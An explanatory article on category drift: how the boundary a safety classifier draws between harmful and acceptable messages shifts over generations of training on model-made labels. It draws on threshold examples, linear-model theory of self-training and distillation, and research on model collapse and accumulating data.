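# Category drift from repeated training on AI-generated labels

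## What it means for a learned category to drift

Companies that run chatbots and social platforms use models to sort messages into categories such as "harmful" and "acceptable". These models learn each category from labeled examples. People used to supply the labels, but other models now supply many of them. In the simplest case, a model labels a batch of messages as harmful or not, developers train a successor on those labels, and the successor labels the next batch. Each round is called a generation. Category drift is a change over generations in the boundary the models draw between categories, which no person chose and no new fact about the messages justifies.

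Parts of such a chain already exist. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety classifier, a model that checks what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. The developers of the Qwen language models wrote a policy listing kinds of harm, had several earlier Qwen models label messages under it, and settled each safety label by vote. They then trained the classifier on more than 1.19 million examples, using both these labels and human ones. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3Guard as one of three judges to label training data for a classifier of conversations about images, so labels had passed from model to model twice. Drift could happen in this kind of chain, but this example doesn't test for it, because the messages and the definitions of harm changed along the way and people checked samples.

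### A threshold on a scale

A category is a rule that assigns a label to each case, such as a threshold. Suppose every message has a harmfulness score between 0 and 1, and the labeller flags any message that scores 0.60 or more, so the category boundary is 0.60. A mild insult that scores 0.55 passes, while a veiled threat at 0.65 and bomb instructions at 0.95 are flagged. The table shows four places where the boundary might be some generations later, and the share of messages each would flag if scores were spread evenly over the scale.

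| Boundary | Outcome | Insult (0.55) | Threat (0.65) | Bomb (0.95) | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | No change | passes | flagged | flagged | 40% |
| 0.50 | Expansion | flagged | flagged | flagged | 50% |
| 0.70 | Contraction | passes | passes | flagged | 30% |
| 0 | Collapse | flagged | flagged | flagged | 100% |

Collapse also occurs when the boundary is above 1, so the labeller flags nothing, or when the labeller's answers no longer depend on the score, so they no longer separate cases.

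Real classifiers are more complicated than this because messages differ in thousands of respects. A boundary can expand for insults while it contracts for medical advice, and a single flag rate would not show either change. Some systems do come close to this simple model. The SafeAtlas classifier, for example, places each case on a one-dimensional risk scale and learns four thresholds that divide the scale into five levels.

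Classifiers trained on the same labels and given the same cut-off can still draw quite different boundaries, because a boundary depends on the scores as much as on the cut-off. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, trained six small classifiers on labels from one larger model, Llama Guard 3, and set the cut-off at 0.5 for all of them. The larger model wrongly flagged 4.8% of 600 harmless prompts. The small classifiers wrongly flagged between 3.8% and 25.2%, and the highest rate came from a simple model that uses word and character counts.

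The mix of training examples can also shift a category. The Qwen developers found that doubling the proportion of safe examples, compared with an even split, led their classifier to move some borderline cases from unsafe to safe. The unsafe category contracted, although the written policy had not changed.

### Three reasons for a rising flag rate

Suppose a platform flagged 40% of messages last year and flags 50% now. It is tempting to conclude that the category has widened. The flag rate, though, depends on two things:

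flag rate = Σ P(x) · f(x)

Here P(x) is the share of messages of kind x, and f(x) is 1 if the labeller flags that kind and 0 if it does not. The rate can rise because P changed, with more truly threatening messages arriving while the boundary stays at 0.60. It can also rise because f changed, either because the boundary moved to 0.50 or because the labeller became more accurate. For example, if an older model missed a fifth of the messages above 0.60, it flagged 32% of an evenly spread batch, and a successor that catches them all flags 40%. This gain in accuracy moves f towards the category that people had in mind all along.

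Readers can seldom tell these apart from published totals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children for January to June 2026. In its document on the first half of 2025, OpenAI explains that several reports may concern the same user or piece of content, and that the count includes supplemental reports. A rise in the total could therefore reflect more users, more abuse, better detection, a wider rule or more follow-up reports.

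Research on changing data streams uses similar terms for different problems. In *Tackling Virtual and Real Concept Drifts* (2021), "virtual" drift is a change in which inputs arrive, and "real" drift is a change in the true boundary, the correct label for a given input. In category drift, the true boundary stays where it was and the learned one moves. Virtual drift can look like category drift. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) points out that inputs may shift into a region where the old model had seen few examples, exposing a boundary that was already wrong there.

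If every generation labels the same fixed set of messages, any change in the flag rate on that set must come from the labeller rather than from a change in the messages. It is harder to tell whether the change is drift or improvement, because that requires something to compare the labels with.

### The reference

A boundary at 0.50 is too low only if some standard, such as a written definition or the judgment of a group of people, puts it at 0.60. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call labelling by a set definition prescriptive, because labellers apply one stated belief, and labelling by personal judgment descriptive, because it surveys what the labellers themselves believe.

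An experiment compared labelling by personal opinion with labelling by guidelines. Sixty people, in three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group gave its personal opinion, another followed detailed guidelines, and the third had only a short definition of hate speech. Agreement within each group was measured on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.20 for personal opinion, 0.78 with detailed guidelines, and 0.15 with the short definition, which was no better than personal opinion.

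A one-line definition is a poor reference for measuring drift because each reader interprets it differently. Detailed guidelines set a clearer boundary, although Röttger and colleagues caution that gaps always remain and labellers must fill them with their own judgment. A panel without guidelines will disagree over a wide range of cases, so it makes sense to track what share of the panel must object to a message before the model flags it. If the model used to flag messages only when at least 60% of the panel found them hateful and now flags them when 30% do, its boundary has expanded relative to the panel.

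The reference must also be independent of the models in the loop. Cruz Filho and colleagues kept their teacher away from the test set because, if it had labelled that set too, every score would have measured only agreement with the teacher. They did not check how well their conversion of the test labels into their own categories matches human judgment, so even this reference has an unknown error. Wang and colleagues drew their own benchmark from the pipeline that produced their training data, so their independent evidence comes from tests on other groups' benchmarks and from a human audit of 4,500 items, which found 94.3% of them correct.

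The reference used to measure drift can itself change. If a company rewrites its policy and retrains its classifier to match, the classifier's boundary shifts, but this isn't drift because the company chose the change. A human panel's judgments may shift without anyone deciding to change them. Psychologists use the term "concept creep" for the widening of harm-related concepts in a society. If developers check a model against a new panel each year, the model could look stable while its judgments and the panel's shift together.

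### What passes from one generation to the next

A pseudo-label is a label that a model assigns and that is then treated as correct in training. A hard pseudo-label names one class, such as "harmful", while a soft one gives probabilities, such as 60% harmful and 40% not. Hard labels discard the model's uncertainty, so a message that barely qualifies as harmful counts as much as instructions for building a bomb. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on a few human labels and many pseudo-labels, and got better results with soft pseudo-labels than with hard ones.

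Some labels fall between hard and soft. The experiment in *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) used soft labels but sharpened them with a "temperature" of 0.1. This made them close to hard labels, since it turns a 60/40 judgment into roughly 98/2.

In the same experiment, the human share, meaning the fraction of each generation's training labels that come freshly from people, falls over time. The first model learned from true labels, the next from an equal mixture of true labels and pseudo-labels, and every later one in the 25-generation run from pseudo-labels alone. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) gives a formula for the mixture in which the human share is α and the remaining 1 − α of the data in generation t is model-made. The formula doesn't account for which cases people label. During the development of *Granite Guardian* (2024), another safety classifier, early versions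 of the model labelled new data so that human annotators could concentrate on the examples that were hardest for the model. Labels on these examples give more direct information about the category's boundary than labels on obvious cases.

Developers also choose whether to replace old data, training each generation only on the newest batch, or accumulate it, adding each batch to all the earlier ones. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied accumulation in *Data Feedback Loops*. One of their experiments began with 20,000 human-labelled images and added 5,000 images each round, 1,000 labelled by humans and 4,000 by a model. After 16 rounds, 36,000 of the 100,000 labels were human. Had they replaced the data each round, the last model would have learned from 1,000 human labels and 4,000 model labels. Accumulation can prevent model collapse, the loss of quality or variety over generations of training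 on model output, according to the earlier work that *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) reviews.

### Inherited, additive and self-reinforcing errors

A successor can be expected to learn its predecessor's mistakes. It matters more which of three things happens to a mistake after that.

- Inherited: the first model puts the boundary at 0.58 where the reference has 0.60, and every successor copies 0.58.
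- Additive: each generation makes a fresh slip of the same size, so the boundary goes to 0.59, 0.58, 0.57.
- Self-reinforcing: a slip of 0.01 produces labels that cause a slip of 0.02, which causes one of 0.04, and by the sixth generation the boundary has passed zero and the category takes in everything.

One equation covers them all. Let d be the gap between the boundary and the reference:

d(next) = a · d(now) + e

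After each round of training, the gap is a times the previous gap, plus any new error e. An inherited error has a = 1 and no new errors after the first. Errors are additive when a = 1 and each round adds a new e. They are self-reinforcing when a is greater than 1 (in the example it is 2). If a is below 1, the errors from earlier rounds shrink with each new round.

Only a self-reinforcing error would make a slight initial lean towards "harmful" keep growing on its own, which is the strong form of the worry about machine-made labels. An inherited error stays the same size, and one good comparison with the reference will find it. Additive errors can become large, and they do so faster when the individual errors point the same way. *Break Step* (2026) illustrates this in text generation. When each generation used fresh random numbers to produce its text, five of eight models drifted slowly. When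 every generation reused the same random numbers, seven of the eight quickly lost diversity, because the same phrases got the same push in each round.

A first and a last measurement aren't enough to tell additive error from self-reinforcing error. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained models repeatedly on their own output and counted a trait as amplified if its score, out of 100, was at least 15 points above the starting model's at the fourth cycle or later. This is a reasonable test for growth, but a trait that rose by 4 points in each of four cycles would pass it, as could one whose increases doubled each cycle. Telling the two apart requires comparing the increases from cycle to cycle, or starting the loop from several different points and checking whether the gaps between the runs widen.

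Training can also make a category boundary harder to correct without moving it further from the reference. Arazo and colleagues describe how a classifier that trains on its own wrong predictions grows more confident in them and resists correction, which they call confirmation bias. They reduced the problem by requiring a minimum number of human-labelled images in every training batch.

One shift in a category can make the next more likely. In an example from Taori and Hashimoto, photographs of female healthcare workers don't show whether each person is a doctor or a nurse, and two-thirds of the existing labels are "nurse". A model that always picks the likelier label will call every new photograph a nurse. Adding 100 of these to a pool of 300 raises the nurse share from 67% to 75%, which makes "nurse" an even safer guess next time. A model that instead picks labels at random in the proportions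 it learned will keep the share at about 67%.

The test on real images is less clear-cut than the example. In activities such as cooking, where about 70% of the people were labeled "female", the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time before any feedback. After 16 rounds in which the model supplied four in five new labels, it did so about 97% of the time. Most of the distortion, about 20 percentage points, therefore came from the initial training, and the feedback loop added about 7 more.

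The Qwen result about safe examples suggests another way drift could happen. If a labeller is permissive, the next model trained on its output gets more "safe" labels, and a larger share of safe examples makes a classifier more permissive. But the Qwen developers measured only one step of this, which can't show whether the effect would grow or die out.

### AI feedback in a chat model

Chat models learn what is acceptable less directly than the classifiers discussed so far. They learn it through AI feedback, in which a model's judgments replace human judgments in training. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic developed the basic procedure in *Constitutional AI*.

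1. A chat model writes two responses to a prompt.
2. A second model, the feedback model, reads both together with a written principle, for instance one asking which response is less harmful, and gives a probability for each.
3. Those probabilities become soft labels for a third model, the preference model, which learns to score responses.
4. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model so that its responses score higher.

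The feedback model only compares responses, so nobody sets a threshold for the category. The boundary appears at the end, in what the chat model will and will not do, but the labels still shape it. Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. When the feedback model reasoned step by step, it became nearly certain of every answer, and the researchers had to limit its probabilities to between 40% and 60% because otherwise the chat model learned to give more extreme responses. Too much training against the preference model also made the chat model overly harsh with harmful requests. A later generation could inherit this tendency, but it is not itself drift because it arose within one generation.

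People supplied 135,296 of the comparisons in this study and the feedback model supplied 182,831, so 43% of the comparison data was human. But the human comparisons were all about helpfulness. The harm comparisons all came from the feedback model, and people influenced them through the 16 written principles and a few worked examples.

These steps become a loop when the finished chat model, or a classifier derived from it, judges responses used to train the next model. Roe and colleagues note that earlier models now take part in this stage of training by writing the candidate responses, ranking them or selecting the examples.

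### The question and the evidence

The question is whether repeating this step over many generations moves a category's boundary, in which direction, and whether each move makes the next one more likely or larger. Researchers can use mathematical models to find the conditions under which a loop would amplify an error, and train real models in sequence to check whether those conditions hold. They can compare the results with chains of human learners, each taught by the one before, and with laboratory studies of how people judge when clear cases become rare. Surveys and text archives record how concepts of harm have widened over decades. The most direct evidence would come from the training pipelines that companies now run, but outsiders have the least access to these.

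## Theory of a model trained only on its predecessor's labels

In the simplest version of the loop, people label only the first batch of messages. Each later generation trains on fresh, real messages labeled entirely by the model before it. This is an extreme case, since pipelines such as Qwen3Guard's also use human labels. It is useful because no new human labels correct the category's boundary, so any movement of the boundary must come from training on the previous model's labels.

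### The threshold example over ten generations

The labeller in the earlier example flags every message with a harmfulness score of 0.60 or more. The numbers are invented for illustration.

If every successor copies its predecessor perfectly, the boundary stays at 0.60 no matter how many generations are trained.

A successor that learns from a limited batch will copy imperfectly. Suppose it trains on about 70 messages spread evenly over the scale, and puts its boundary halfway between the highest-scoring message that passed and the lowest-scoring message that its predecessor flagged. It will typically miss the predecessor's boundary by 0.01, upwards as often as downwards. These errors partly cancel, so the boundary follows a random walk, and its typical displacement grows with the square root of the number of generations:

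0.01 × √10 ≈ 0.03

About two-thirds of such runs would end between 0.57 and 0.63. After 100 generations, the typical displacement would be 0.10. The category is equally likely to expand or contract, and nothing pulls a run back towards 0.60, because each successor fits only its predecessor's boundary.

Now suppose the successor is cautious and flags everything above the highest-scoring message that passed. With 50 evenly spread messages, this rule lowers the boundary by about 0.02 per generation on average. After ten generations the boundary is at 0.40, and the flagged share has risen from 40% to 60%. This downward drift comes from the successor's inductive bias, meaning how it treats scores for which it has no examples. The drift also depends on batch size, and with 5,000 messages the same rule would lower the boundary by only 0.0002 per generation.

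This lean adds the same amount to the gap at every step, so it accumulates without reinforcing itself. In the equation for the gap, d(next) = a · d(now) + e, this means e is 0.02 and a is exactly 1. The table keeps e at 0.02 and changes only a.

| a | Boundary after 5 generations | After 10 | Share flagged after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 49% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 1.2 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 92% |

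When *a* is 0.8, the boundary settles at 0.50. When *a* is 1.2, the boundary passes zero in the eleventh generation and the category collapses. Fresh human labels are one way to bring *a* below 1.

Even the cautious rule can produce growing steps if the messages are unevenly spread, because each step is about as wide as the gap between neighbouring messages. If messages become sparser towards the bottom of the scale, each step moves the boundary into a region with wider gaps, so the next step is larger and the drift is self-reinforcing. If messages crowd the bottom of the scale, as they would where most messages are harmless, the steps shrink and the drift is self-limiting.

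### Copying with too few examples

Real models weigh many features at once. *Model Collapse Demystified* (Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, 2024) analyzes the linear case for regression, in which a model predicts a number, such as a harmfulness score, instead of a class. Each input is a list of d numbers drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and its true score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights w₀. In each generation, the current model scores T fresh inputs, random noise is added to the scores, and a new model is fitted to them by least squares.

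If T is larger than d by at least 2, the expected squared error after n generations is approximately

error(n) = error(0) + n · σ² · d / (T − d)

Here error(0) is the error of a model trained on true labels, and σ² is the variance of the noise added at each generation. In one of the paper's simulations, d is 300, T is 600 and σ is 0.2, so each generation adds 0.04 to the error. After ten generations the formula gives about 0.40, compared with 0.004 for a model trained on 1,000 examples with true labels. As in the random walk, but in many dimensions, the squared error grows in proportion to n, so the typical distance from the truth grows with the square root of n.

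The error grows more slowly if each generation trains on more examples than the last. If the second generation trains on twice as many examples as the first, the third on three times as many and so on, the error grows with the logarithm of the number of generations. Ten generations then add about 2.9 times the error of one generation, instead of ten times. If the labels contain no noise, each model recovers its predecessor's weights exactly.

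That changes when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Even noise-free labels then leave part of the weights undetermined, and the standard least-squares solution sets that part to zero. Geometrically, the new weights are a projection of the old ones, like the shadow of a stick on a floor. The batch of inputs determines the angle of the floor. With fresh inputs each time, the n-th labeller is a shadow of a shadow:

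w(n) = P(n−1) · … · P(1) · P(0) · w₀

Each P is the projection for one generation's batch. When the inputs vary equally in all directions and T is half of d, each projection halves the squared length of the weights on average. About a thousandth of the squared length remains after ten generations, and the weights approach zero as the number of generations grows.

The effect on a category depends on how the developer turns scores into labels. If the cut-off stays at a level that 16% of true scores exceed, the category empties as the scores shrink towards zero. The model flags 8% of cases after one generation, 2% after two, and soon none. If the cut-off is zero, the model keeps flagging half of all cases, so the flag rate stays stable, but its labels become less accurate because the projections also turn the weights away from their original direction. The labels agree with the true ones on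 75% of cases after one generation and 51% after ten, close to the 50% expected by chance.

This loss compounds without reinforcing itself. Each generation removes half of what is left, so the changes become smaller as the weights approach zero.

The continuing loss also depends on each generation using fresh inputs. Even when the inputs are real, each new batch leaves a different part of the weights undetermined, so each generation loses more. If every generation reuses the first batch, the projection is the same each time, and repeating it changes nothing. The first model's error then passes to every successor unchanged.

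### Why a few repetitions can help

Human labels contain mistakes, and the first model learns some of them. The projections that erase what it has learned correctly can also erase these mistakes. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, worked out which is erased first. They too used linear regression with more dimensions than examples and fresh inputs at every step. Noise enters only through the first set of labels, and every later label is the previous model's exact prediction.

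In their simplest case, one feature varies more than the rest and carries all the information about the correct score. The total error after t repetitions is the sum of two parts:

- Lost signal: B(t) = r² · s · (1 − k^(t+1))²
- Random error: V(t) = V(t−1) / (1 + τ) + (τ · r² / s) · k^(2t+2), starting from V(0) = σ² / τ + (τ · r² / s) · k²

The strength of the informative feature, s, is its variance when every other feature has a variance of 1. Its true weight is r, and σ² is the noise in the human labels. τ is d/T − 1, so it is larger when there are fewer examples. The fraction of the signal that remains after each fit is k = s / (s + τ). The second term of V is new random error, which arises because each batch of inputs is a different random sample.

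The table shows this calculation for a strong feature (s = 25), with τ, r and σ all set to 1. The small mismatch in the first row is due to rounding.

| Repetitions | Lost signal | Random error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |

The total error falls for the first two repetitions, then rises and eventually approaches 25, the error of a model that predicts zero for every input. Someone who checked only the first two repetitions would see the error fall and conclude that training on a predecessor's labels is safe.

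The U shape appears only if some features vary more than others. If all features vary equally, signal and noise fade at the same rate, and the error either falls throughout or rises throughout, depending on how noisy the first labels were. If examples outnumber dimensions, the projections change nothing, so the error stays the same.

When several features carry information, the weak ones fade first. With τ = 1, a feature of strength 25 keeps 96% of its signal at each fit, and one of strength 2 keeps 67%. After ten repetitions, the strong feature has about 65% of its signal left and the weak one has 1%. If slurs were a strong feature of harmful messages and the wording of veiled threats a weak one, a classifier that behaved like this would keep catching slurs long after it had stopped catching veiled threats, and its category of harmful messages would narrow to the most obvious cases.

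Wu and colleagues also tested the procedure by training ResNet-50, a deep neural network for images, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They corrupted 40% of the first model's labels, then trained four successors from scratch, each on 10,000 images labelled by its predecessor. The error rate fell from 47.7% to 43.6% by the second successor, then rose to 45.0% by the fourth. When they corrupted 80% of the labels, the error rate fell with every successor. This matches the theory's prediction that noisier labels leave more errors to correct, but a rise of 1.4 percentage points over two generations is weak evidence of what would happen over fifty.

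A developer could stop repeating the training when the error is near its lowest. The paper provides a formula that estimates the error after each repetition using only the original labelled data. But this helps only a developer who knows that the labels are machine-made and how many generations of relabelling produced them.

### Self-training with two classes

Takahashi (2026), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, analysed a model that sorts inputs from two overlapping clouds into two classes, one per cloud. The model uses its weights to score each input, adds a constant called the bias term, and chooses the class by whether the result is above or below zero. People label the first batch. In each later round, the current model labels a fresh batch, and a new model is trained on those labels with a penalty on large weights. The analysis uses the replica method,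 a technique from statistical physics that includes a step that has not been rigorously proved, but its predictions closely matched simulations with 8,192 dimensions.

The best way to run the loop depends on the number of rounds. With only a few, it works best to keep just the messages that the model labels confidently, use nearly hard labels and let the weights change a lot each round. With hundreds of rounds, soft labels and a very weak penalty work better, so that each model differs only slightly from the last.

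Small changes work because shrinking them reduces the noise variance faster than the signal. Halving the size of each change halves the signal gained per round but cuts the noise variance to a quarter. Doubling the number of rounds then gives the same total signal with half the total noise variance.

A model can gain signal from its own labels because the inputs contain information about the classes. The unlabelled messages form two clusters, and the direction between them shows how the classes differ, so the model only has to match clusters to classes roughly. The inputs to the regression models above don't form clusters, so they lack this information.

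Let M measure how well the weights point along the line between the two clouds, from 0 for no relation to 1 for perfect alignment. In the limit of very small changes,

dM/dt = C · M · (1 − M)

where C is positive as long as the labels carry some signal. With C held at 1, a model that starts at 0.10 reaches 0.23, 0.45 and 0.69 after one, two and three units of time. The gains grow at first because a better model produces better labels, and they shrink as M approaches 1. So there is self-reinforcement here, and it makes the classifier more accurate. It requires a first model that is better than chance and, in the case Takahashi solved exactly, batches with more examples than dimensions.

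### Which way the boundary moves for a rare class

The direction of the weights is only half of the classifier. When the classes are of unequal size, the bias term goes wrong, and Takahashi's equations show which way. For a model that minimises squared error,

B(t) = B(t−1) + (2ρ − 1) · (m(t−1) − m(t))

B is the bias term, ρ is the rare class's share of the inputs, and m is the weight along the line between the clouds. On that line, the centre of the rare class is at +1 and the centre of the common class is at −1. The score at position u is m · u + B, so the boundary is at u = −B/m.

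Since ρ is below one half, 2ρ − 1 is negative. The penalty shrinks m in every round, so m(t−1) − m(t) is positive and B becomes more negative. Both changes raise −B/m, so the boundary moves towards the centre of the rare class and then past it, and the rare class contracts.

The equation also means that the average score, B + (2ρ − 1) · m, never changes. The penalty applies to the weights but not the bias term, so the scores of all inputs move closer to this average. A model trained on mostly common cases normally has a negative average score, so every input eventually falls on the common side.

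In the following illustration, a quarter of the cases are rare, the average score is −0.5, the weights already point in the best direction, and each cloud has a variance of 0.75.

| m | B | Boundary | Rare cases caught | Common cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 72% | 4% |
| 0.25 | −0.375 | 1.5 | 28% | 0.2% |
| 0.125 | −0.4375 | 3.5 | 0.2% | about 0% |

The weight m decays exponentially, so each halving takes the same number of rounds. The boundary moves by 1 over the first halving and by 2 over the second, and it would move by 4 over the third. This is self-reinforcing drift in the strict sense, with a equal to 2 for each halving. It requires only unequal classes and a penalty that applies to one part of the model but not to another, so it can happen even when the messages stay the same and nobody's judgment is biased.

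Drift shrinks whichever category is rare in the training batches. The harmful category contracts when harmful messages are rare, but it expands if a developer fills the batches mostly with harmful messages, because acceptable messages are then the rare class. The theory therefore does not support the idea that concepts of harm inherently widen when models learn from other models.

The model may be getting better at ranking messages while the boundary drifts, because M is still rising. An evaluation that checks only whether harmful messages score higher than harmless ones would then show progress even if the classifier were close to flagging nothing.

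### Fixing the bias term and hardening the labels

Takahashi first tuned the penalty and discarded uncertain labels. With classes of equal size and many rounds, self-training came close to a model trained on the same amount of data with true labels. With unequal classes a gap remained, and without further remedies it was measurable even when the rare class made up 49.5% of cases.

Two changes nearly closed the gap: fixing the bias term at the value the first model learned from human labels, and gradually sharpening the pseudo-labels. The sharpening multiplies each score by 1 + a·t before converting it into a probability, where a is now a small constant that sets the pace. A 60/40 label becomes 69/31 when the factor is 2 and 88/12 when it is 5. Sharper labels require larger weights to fit them, which offsets the shrinkage from the penalty. The labels should stay soft in the early rounds, while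 the weights are still turning towards the right direction.

Fixing the bias term isn't enough if the weights keep shrinking. In the illustration, with B held at −0.25, the boundary still moves from 0.5 to 2 as m falls from 0.5 to 0.125. That is slower than the move to 3.5, but the model still loses most rare cases. With both remedies, self-training nearly matched training on true labels even when the rare class was 20% of cases.

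Fixing the bias term departs slightly from the pure case, since every generation now uses one number from the human-labelled batch. Takahashi expects this number to be good enough unless the first batch was very small. The remedy would also need revision if the rare class became more or less common, because the best boundary depends on how common it is.

### Relabelling the same cases

In the NeurIPS paper *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025) studied a close relative of this loop called self-distillation, in which a model trains a copy of itself. The two clouds and the linear classifier are the same, but every generation relabels the original inputs instead of a fresh batch. Some of the original labels are wrong, and they chose the settings at each stage to minimise the error.

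Most of the benefit came from correcting wrong labels. A classifier trained on many examples will disagree with some of the mistaken labels, and its own labels then replace them. Hard labels corrected mistakes nearly as well as soft ones. When the original labels contained no mistakes, so that only the extra detail in soft labels could help, the improvement was below 0.4%. The comparison of hard and soft labels covered only one repetition, so it need not conflict with Takahashi's finding that soft labels are essential in long runs.

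With at least ten examples per dimension, three repetitions brought the error close to that of a model trained on perfect labels, even though 40% of the original labels were wrong. With very few examples, repetition barely helped. Repetition helped most between these two cases, where the first model was good enough to correct labels but could still improve.

Continuing for too long can undo all of this. With equal classes and a very strong penalty, the error tends to 50%, the level of random guessing, whenever

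α < Δ²

where α is the number of examples per dimension and Δ is the variance within each cloud. With one example per dimension and a variance of 1.2, for instance, the loop ends in guessing, because 1.0 is less than 1.44. Under such a strong penalty, each refit multiplies the weights by the same matrix, which the inputs determine. Repeated multiplication picks out the direction in which those particular inputs vary most. If the data are too few for their noise, this direction has nothing to do with the classes. The end point then reflects the sample and the learning rule, and the original labels no longer matter.

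This result differs from that of Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that reusing inputs stops the loss after one generation, because the learning rules differ. Least squares without a penalty exactly reproduces the previous model's scores on the reused inputs, so a second fit changes nothing. A strongly penalised fit never reproduces them exactly, so the weights change every time. Whether reused data are safe therefore depends on how each model is trained.

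Unequal class sizes caused the same problem as in Takahashi's analysis. The direction of the weights improved from stage to stage, but the bias term grew too large relative to the weights, so the classifier tended to put most cases in one class. Holding the bias term at its initial value again helped, and in this setting it brought the classifier close to the best possible one.

Takanami and colleagues also tested photographs of cats and dogs, with 40% of the labels flipped. They retrained only the last layer of a ResNet, and one repetition improved performance by about 5% for medium-sized datasets. The improvement supports the account of how wrong labels get corrected, but a single repetition can't show the later decline.

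### From linear models to large networks

Dohmatob and colleagues note that their formulas apply not only to straight-line models but also to kernel methods, which fit curved functions by first converting each input into a much longer list of features. Very wide neural networks behave like kernel methods under some training conditions, in which their features stay fixed. Large networks normally learn their features during training, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether this would preserve the signal or make the drift worse.

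The direction of drift also depends on the weights from which training starts. In the regression models, whatever the examples leave undetermined goes to zero. If a linear model instead starts from earlier weights and trains by gradient descent, the undetermined part stays at its starting value, so repeating the loop from the same weights moves the labeller towards them. Developers usually build a safety classifier by fine-tuning, or further training, a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. By analogy, a chain of fine-tuned classifiers might drift towards the original language model's notion of harm, much as chains of learners can converge on what they were already inclined to believe. The linear theory can't predict whether that notion would be wider or narrower than the written policy.

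If each generation instead starts from its predecessor's weights, it already fits the predecessor's soft labels perfectly, so without a penalty, further training does not change it. Training on hard labels would still change the model, because they discard the predecessor's uncertainty.

A linear classifier also has a single flat boundary, so unlike a large network, it can't easily represent a category that expands for insults while contracting for medical advice. The equations don't include a written policy that a language model reads in every generation. Such a policy could keep the boundary in place even when every label is machine-made, provided that the models keep interpreting it the same way.

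For these reasons, the speeds of drift in the examples don't transfer to real systems, but the mechanisms are easier to look for. A developer could test each generation on the same human-labelled cases and measure separately how well it ranks them and where it puts its cut-off. If the ranking holds while the cut-off moves, the fault resembles the one in Takahashi's model, and resetting the cut-off would repair it. If the ranking of subtle cases gets worse first, the model is losing weak features, and changing the cut-off won't restore them.

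## Model collapse and how much human labelling prevents drift

Most developers keep people involved by reusing old human labels, collecting some new ones or checking a sample of the machine-made ones. Researchers first asked how much human input repeated training needs when they studied models that generate text or images, where they feared model collapse. Only some of their findings apply to labels.

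### How rare cases disappear

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic mechanism. Suppose a model learns exactly how often each kind of message occurs in its training data, then writes the next training set by drawing M messages at random in those proportions. A kind with share q will be missing from the new set with probability (1 − q)^M. If one message in 1,000 is a veiled threat and the new set holds 1,000 messages, there is a 37% chance that it contains no veiled threats. If that happens, the next model never writes one, so the loss is permanent. Rare kinds tend to disappear first, but the process continues until only one kind is left. Each kind's chance of being the last one left equals its original share.

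This happens even to a perfect learner, because finite samples alone cause it. Real models add other errors, because a network may be too simple to represent the data or its training procedure may favour some solutions over others. If a model gives too much probability to a kind of text that never occurred in its data, it will generate some, and its successor will learn it as real data. The researchers proved that, in the simple case of a bell curve repeatedly refitted to its own samples, the variance shrinks to zero while the expected distance from the original data grows without limit.

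Shumailov and colleagues' main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each later model on text generated by the one before it. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34 (lower perplexity means better text prediction). When they kept none of the original text, later models lost some of this gain, a change they report as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the loss was minor. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The models generated text using beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, and this probably removed unusual text faster than random sampling would have.

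### Keeping the old data

In that experiment, the generated data replaced most or all of the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping the earlier data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, had each model write a new dataset as large as the original, and either replaced the old stories with the new ones or added the new ones to them. The error on real stories rose from generation to generation when the old stories were replaced, but stayed level or fell when they were kept.

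Accumulation also gives later models more data to train on, so the researchers ran a control in which the dataset grew at the same pace but contained only generated stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly. The old data therefore helped partly because some of it was real.

Results for other kinds of data were less uniform. A model that generates the shapes of molecules kept a steady error over eight rounds of accumulation, but one that generates faces got slowly worse even with accumulation. Its pictures still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer showed details such as glasses.

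The researchers explained the difference using the regression model from the previous section, in which each model predicts a score and random noise enters the labels at every generation. If E is the error of the first model, then after n generations

replace: error(n) = E · n

accumulate: error(n) = E · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds 1.64 · E

The n-th batch makes up 1/n of the accumulated data, so its noise moves the fit 1/n as far, and adds 1/n² as much squared error, as it would if the model were trained on that batch alone. In the earlier simulation, where E was 0.04, accumulating the data would have kept the squared error after ten generations to 0.06 instead of 0.40.

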